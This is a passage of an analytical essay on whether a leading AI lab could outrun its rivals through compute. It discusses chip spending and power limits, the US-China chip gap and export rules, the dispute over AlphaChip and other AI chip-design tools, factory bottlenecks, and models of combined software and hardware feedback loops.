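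The supply of money and electricity limits every lab. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if this spending more than doubles each year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically. Anthropic also names chip fabrication and the expansion of electricity grids as possible limits on AI progress.

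Scarcity makes it harder for the leader to grow, but it may also protect the leader's position. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years. Even a well-funded challenger might have to wait years for a site and power if the best are already taken. So far, however, challengers have managed to build. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites built for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held it.

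One lab could outrun its rivals through revenue alone, but this seems unlikely while several of them have independent sources of money. It would take years, and the leader would have to announce many of its orders long before the chips arrived. A more plausible danger is that revenue gives one lab two or three times as many chips as its rivals just before research becomes fully automated, when extra chips could be worth far more.

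### The gap between the United States and China

Computing power differs more between countries than between the leading American labs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample of supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. These shares are based on where the chips are, so any chips a Chinese company rents abroad don't count toward China's.

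Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so power isn't the main problem, but Huawei's chips use it less efficiently. Horinger gets about 480 H100 equivalents from each megawatt, roughly half of what Epoch AI assumes for a mixture of Nvidia and Google chips.

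The number of chips Huawei can make is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over that period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will rise from almost 3-fold to 9-fold. Together, these figures imply that the chips Nvidia makes will have about 200 times the total computing power of Huawei's in 2026, and about 100 times in 2028.

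Chinese developers have also found domestic chips hard to use for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model in 2025. If Meituan's claim is true, these problems no longer rule out training on domestic chips, but Chinese labs still have good reason to want Nvidia chips.

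How many chips China gets depends heavily on American policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100, so the exports would equal about 1.7 times OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025.

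Chinese labs have also used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them get around American export controls. To restrict this, the United States now requires a licence for advanced AI chips going into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

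Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model, could be among the labs most affected. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a licensing rule may not cut off all access. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot released it. If each new model starts equally far behind, doubling the time between releases would increase Moonshot's lag just before the next release from about eight months to fourteen.

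Chip controls of this kind help American labs stay ahead of Chinese ones, but they don't stop one American lab from outrunning the others. If one did, it would face fewer foreign rivals strong enough to check it.

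## Could better chip design let one lab break away?

So far, labs have mostly competed for chips that other companies design and make. AI could change both steps. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI to work on the next design. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and power stations they need. A lab that had one of these loops to itself would gain an advantage that rivals couldn't copy just by hearing about a new method. But both loops require manufacturing, so they are much slower than the software loop.

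### How long does a new chip take?

Engineers begin with a chip's architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory it has, and how data moves between them. They describe the circuits in code and check, mostly by simulation, that they work as intended. During layout, they decide where each circuit sits on the silicon. At tape-out, they send the finished design to a factory, which builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers in a thousand or more steps. Each chip is then packaged with its memory. If the first samples contain a serious mistake, engineers have to correct the design and repeat part of the manufacturing.

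| Stage | Rough typical time | How much AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 to 6 months | A lot, if it can predict how a design will perform |
| Circuit design and verification | 9 to 12 months | A lot |
| Layout | 3 to 6 months | A lot |
| Manufacture | 3 to 5 months | Little |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | Little |
| Checking and correcting the first chips | 3 to 6 months | Some |
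| Installation in a finished data centre | A few weeks | Little |
| Building a new data centre | About 2 years | Little without robots |
| Building a new chip factory | 3 to 5 years | Little without robots |

According to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, AI is now cutting the total time for the design stages from the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year.

Suppose designing a chip takes 20 months, making the first samples takes 5, checking them takes 4, volume production takes 5 and installation takes 1, for a total of 35 months. If AI could design the chip instantly, the cycle would still take 15 months, so it would be only about 2.3 times as fast.

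Real delays can be longer. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) dates the tape-out of Trillium, Google's sixth-generation AI chip, to October 2022. Google made Trillium generally available to cloud customers in December 2024, though it may have used the chip internally before then.

A software explosion could be largely over before a new chip arrives. In the simulated race with median inputs, the leader's advantage peaked after about six months. Even if the leader could design a chip instantly on the first day, it would arrive well after that peak. Better chips are therefore more likely to matter if software progress is slower than in that simulation, or if the leader already has an unusually good chip in production.

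### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google has used AI for chip layout since 2020. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and places one component at a time, then receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It trains on parts of earlier chips before laying out a new one. Google reports that AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months.

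Google used AlphaChip's layouts for 10 blocks of the v5e version of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), then 15 blocks of the v5p and 25 of Trillium. By Google's figures, the wires were a few per cent shorter than in layouts by its own engineers, and the margin grew with each generation. Shorter wires save power and carry signals faster, but a gain of this size doesn't come close to doubling a chip's performance.

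Other researchers dispute even that gain. In a 2023 conference paper, a group that included the chip design specialist Andrew Kahng found that simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip's method. This much older technique makes random changes to a layout and accepts bad ones less and less often as it runs.

Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, replied with Dean that the critics hadn't run the method properly. They said the critics had skipped the practice stage, although AlphaChip had needed 48 hours without practice to approach the layout it could produce for one processor in 6 hours with practice. The critics had also used 26 parallel processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technology, according to the reply. It also reported that in a blind test at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat two leading commercial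 programs by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, not counting ties. *Nature*, which had published the original work, investigated the complaints and upheld the work in 2024.

The critics then repeated their tests to address most of these objections. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used the trained version of AlphaChip that Google had released, and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised. They raised the number of parallel processes to 256, doubled the length of training and added designs for more modern technology. Simulated annealing and human experts still produced better layouts, with far less computing.

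The revised tests address most of Google's objections, but they don't show how well AlphaChip works inside Google, where it can train on designs that outsiders never see. Google's continued use of it on chips worth billions of dollars is some evidence that it helps. But it could be useful without being better than the best conventional tools, in which case a rival that buys those tools would be at very little disadvantage.

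### What newer systems have achieved

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, repeatedly rewrites a program, tests the results and builds on the best versions. In 2025 it found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the smaller circuit was correct. However, their ordinary design software later found the same saving, so the chip would have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

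A year later the agent had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). One of its circuits has gone into the next generation of the chip. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called the design "counterintuitive yet efficient", but Google hasn't published how large the gain is. The agent also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

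AlphaEvolve's published gains in computing come from better software for chips that Google already had. It made an important operation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which shortened training by about 1%. It also found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Both gains are small, but Google got them without waiting for new chips to be made.

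Start-ups have made larger claims. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified a chip called Redwood in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. The design has not yet been manufactured and so far runs only on a reprogrammable chip that can imitate other circuits. iFeng's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026) reports the company's projection that a manufactured Redwood would run models 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano on 47% of the power. That works out to about 3.7 times the performance per watt. But the Jetson is a small computer for devices such as robots, and beating it is much easier than beating the chips in a frontier lab's data centre.

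Redwood is also an early example of the chip technology loop. The company's chief executive said an AI model running on Redwood had found ways to improve the chip, but called the work very early and gave no figure for the improvement.

Another AI-designed processor, Frostbite, had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 test programs that AI hadn't tuned. Frostbite is a general-purpose processor, so neither figure measures how much AI could improve a chip for training large models.

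Frontier labs are designing chips too. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took about nine months to reach tape-out with Jalapeño, a chip for running models. That would be roughly half the usual time, though it's unclear how much of the saving came from AI. OpenAI is also developing a specialised model with Synopsys, which makes chip-design software.

The creators of AlphaChip founded Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $4 billion. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a general-purpose version of the model behind its chip design platform. The model's published scores are for coding rather than chip design, so they don't show whether the platform produces better hardware.

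No one has yet shown that any of these systems gives a frontier lab a large hardware advantage. There is stronger evidence that they speed up design, which would let a lab fit its chips to its newest models instead of guessing two years ahead what those models will need.

### A better design still waits for a factory

Most AI companies depend on the same few manufacturers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and many others. It prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nearly all the high-speed memory in AI chips comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The specialised packaging that joins this memory to the processor has been in short supply.

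Customers reserve capacity well in advance through forecasts and long contracts, and some pay deposits that help fund new production lines. A lab that designs an excellent chip in two weeks has no claim on wafers Nvidia has already booked. It must use its own reserved capacity, buy someone else's, or wait.

The queue limits how many wafers a lab gets, but not how much computing each one provides. Suppose a lab's compute is due to grow from 1 unit to 4 in a year, and all its new chips turn out to be twice as good as planned. The 3 units it adds become 6, so it ends the year with 7 units instead of 4, or 1.75 times as much. If r is 1 and the advantage lasts, the formula for labs with unequal chips gives it about three times the effective compute of a rival with ordinary chips.

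A design that doubles only the speed of arithmetic would help less, because chips that run large models often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If memory is the bottleneck, a faster processor may just be idle for more of the time.

Shared manufacturing keeps labs closer together when the best chip designs are for sale. If AI helps Nvidia build a better chip, every lab that can afford it benefits at about the same time. Google designs TPUs for itself but also rents them to other companies, including Anthropic. It could keep a much better TPU to itself, but it would lose the rental income.

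Other advantages are harder to share. Companies keep most real chip designs private, so Google and Nvidia can train AI on decades of engineering work that a new entrant can't buy. A lab might also design a chip around a secret training method. Rivals that got hold of the chip couldn't make full use of it until they also discovered the method.

Buying factory capacity in advance could matter even more than a good design. Suppose a factory can make 100 wafers a month, of which two labs take 30 each and other customers take 40. If one lab pays for another 30 and everyone else's share shrinks in proportion, its rival is left with about 17. The first lab then gets 3.5 times as many new chips as its rival, instead of the same number. This would be very expensive, and manufacturers have good reason to refuse, because depending on one dominant customer would leave them vulnerable if that customer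 failed.

A lab with its own factory could choose what to make first. It would still depend on ASML for machines and, unless it produced its own memory, on the memory makers. It would also have to match TSMC's skill at making chips with few defects, which TSMC built up over decades of production for many customers.

### When two weak loops accelerate together

Even if neither software nor chip research can sustain an acceleration alone, the two together might. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, models an economy as a network in which discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second kind of feedback. Growth becomes explosive, or keeps speeding up, if the combined feedback outweighs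 the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues build on this work and give a general rule: multiply the strengths of the links around each loop, then add up the loops. With just two fields, software and chips, the condition for acceleration is roughly

r for software + (φ × r for chips) > 1

Here φ (phi) measures how strongly chip research responds to AI labour. It is 1 if AI does all the chip research and 0.05 if a 1% increase in AI labour raises the total research effort by 0.05%.

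The two terms are added because a lab's supply of AI labour depends on its software efficiency multiplied by the performance of its chips. Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chips, and AI does all the research in both fields. When AI labour doubles, software eventually improves by 0.8 doublings and chips by 0.5. Together these gains produce another 1.3 doublings of AI labour, so progress accelerates, whereas with software alone it would slow.

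Automating a little chip research could be enough, because chip research has had high returns in the past. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and 2014. According to the economists Bloom and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, research effort rose 18-fold over that period, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which gives an r of about 5. With φ at 0.05, chip research would add 0.25 to the total, so software would need an r of only 0.75 instead of 1.

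This helps to explain a result in the NBER paper. In a simulation based on recent trends, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The infinity is an artefact, as it was in the two-lab model, and the authors describe the simulation as simple. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the acceleration if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. AI may not do so quickly enough in chip manufacturing, where much of the past improvement came from slow experiments with materials and machines. Better design alone might have much lower returns than the historical figure of 5.

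An industry can accelerate without one lab running away from the rest. If two labs buy the same improved chips at the same time, their compute grows by the same factor, so any gap between them still comes from their algorithms. If r for software is 0.8, that gap shrinks, as in the two-lab model, and better chips make it shrink sooner because both labs can do more research. The industry as a whole can still speed up, because chips and software together pass the threshold.

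If the leader keeps the improved chips for itself, its research can accelerate while its rival's slows down. The gap then grows until the leader runs out of improvements or factory capacity. AI-driven chip design is therefore much more dangerous when the leader keeps the chips than when both labs can use them, even if the AI designing them is equally good. When r for software is above 1, the leader pulls away even with shared chips, and better hardware makes it pull away sooner.

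### How much further could hardware go?

Chip technology may have a lower ceiling than software. Davidson and colleagues put the software ceiling about 13 orders of magnitude away. In the same note, they cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. That is fewer than eight doublings, so the high returns of past decades can't continue for long without a new kind of chip.

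Better-designed chips might use energy far more efficiently. Landauer's principle in physics implies that a computer can't erase more than about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule of energy. If each operation erases about 10 bits, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory exceed this limit, but nobody knows whether they would be practical.

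Davidson and colleagues used the supply of energy to estimate how much chip production could grow. AI chips used perhaps 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when the note appeared in February 2025. Their share could grow about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could expand the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of between five and six orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

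| What AI improves | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software only | About 13 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip technology | About 19 |
| Software, chip technology and production on Earth | About 24 |
| The same, using all the sun's energy | About 33 |

These figures describe how far progress could go, not how soon. A lab can change its software in days, but a loop that includes production requires building mines, power stations and factories. Even if robots cut the time to build a chip factory from four years to one, a rival would have time to notice and respond. The leader would also find the construction hard to hide, because it would need land, permits and thousands of suppliers.

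AI might speed up parts of manufacturing before robots can build whole factories. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a semiconductor manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. Faster simulation helps engineers choose which processes to try, though they still have to test the promising ones on real wafers.

### Could anyone build a closed supply chain?

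China has the strongest reason to try, because export controls prevent ASML from selling it the most advanced lithography machines. Chinese factories have to print fine circuits with older equipment, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC manufactures, and Chinese firms are also trying to replace foreign memory and tools. Improvements within this supply chain wouldn't automatically reach American labs the way a better Nvidia chip would.

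China's chip supply chain is more closed than TSMC's, but it produces far less. On Epoch AI's figures, the chips Nvidia produces in 2028 will have about 100 times the total computing power of Huawei's. If AI made Huawei's designs four times as good and Nvidia's stayed the same, Nvidia's chips would still have 25 times as much. China could give one national lab first claim on every domestic chip, which might put that lab far ahead of other Chinese labs but still behind the American ones. To catch up through hardware, China would need AI to improve its manufacturing, where experiments are slow and know-how is hard to copy.

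Even the United States would have to replace suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to build a complete chip supply chain. A single company would find it harder still. One advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars and relies on chemicals, optics and machine parts from specialists in several countries.

But a government could favour one lab without having a complete supply chain. TSMC now has factories in Arizona, and the American government could require companies on its territory to fill that lab's orders first. The lab would get new chips as soon as the factories could finish them, years before it could build a factory of its own, and its American rivals would have to wait.
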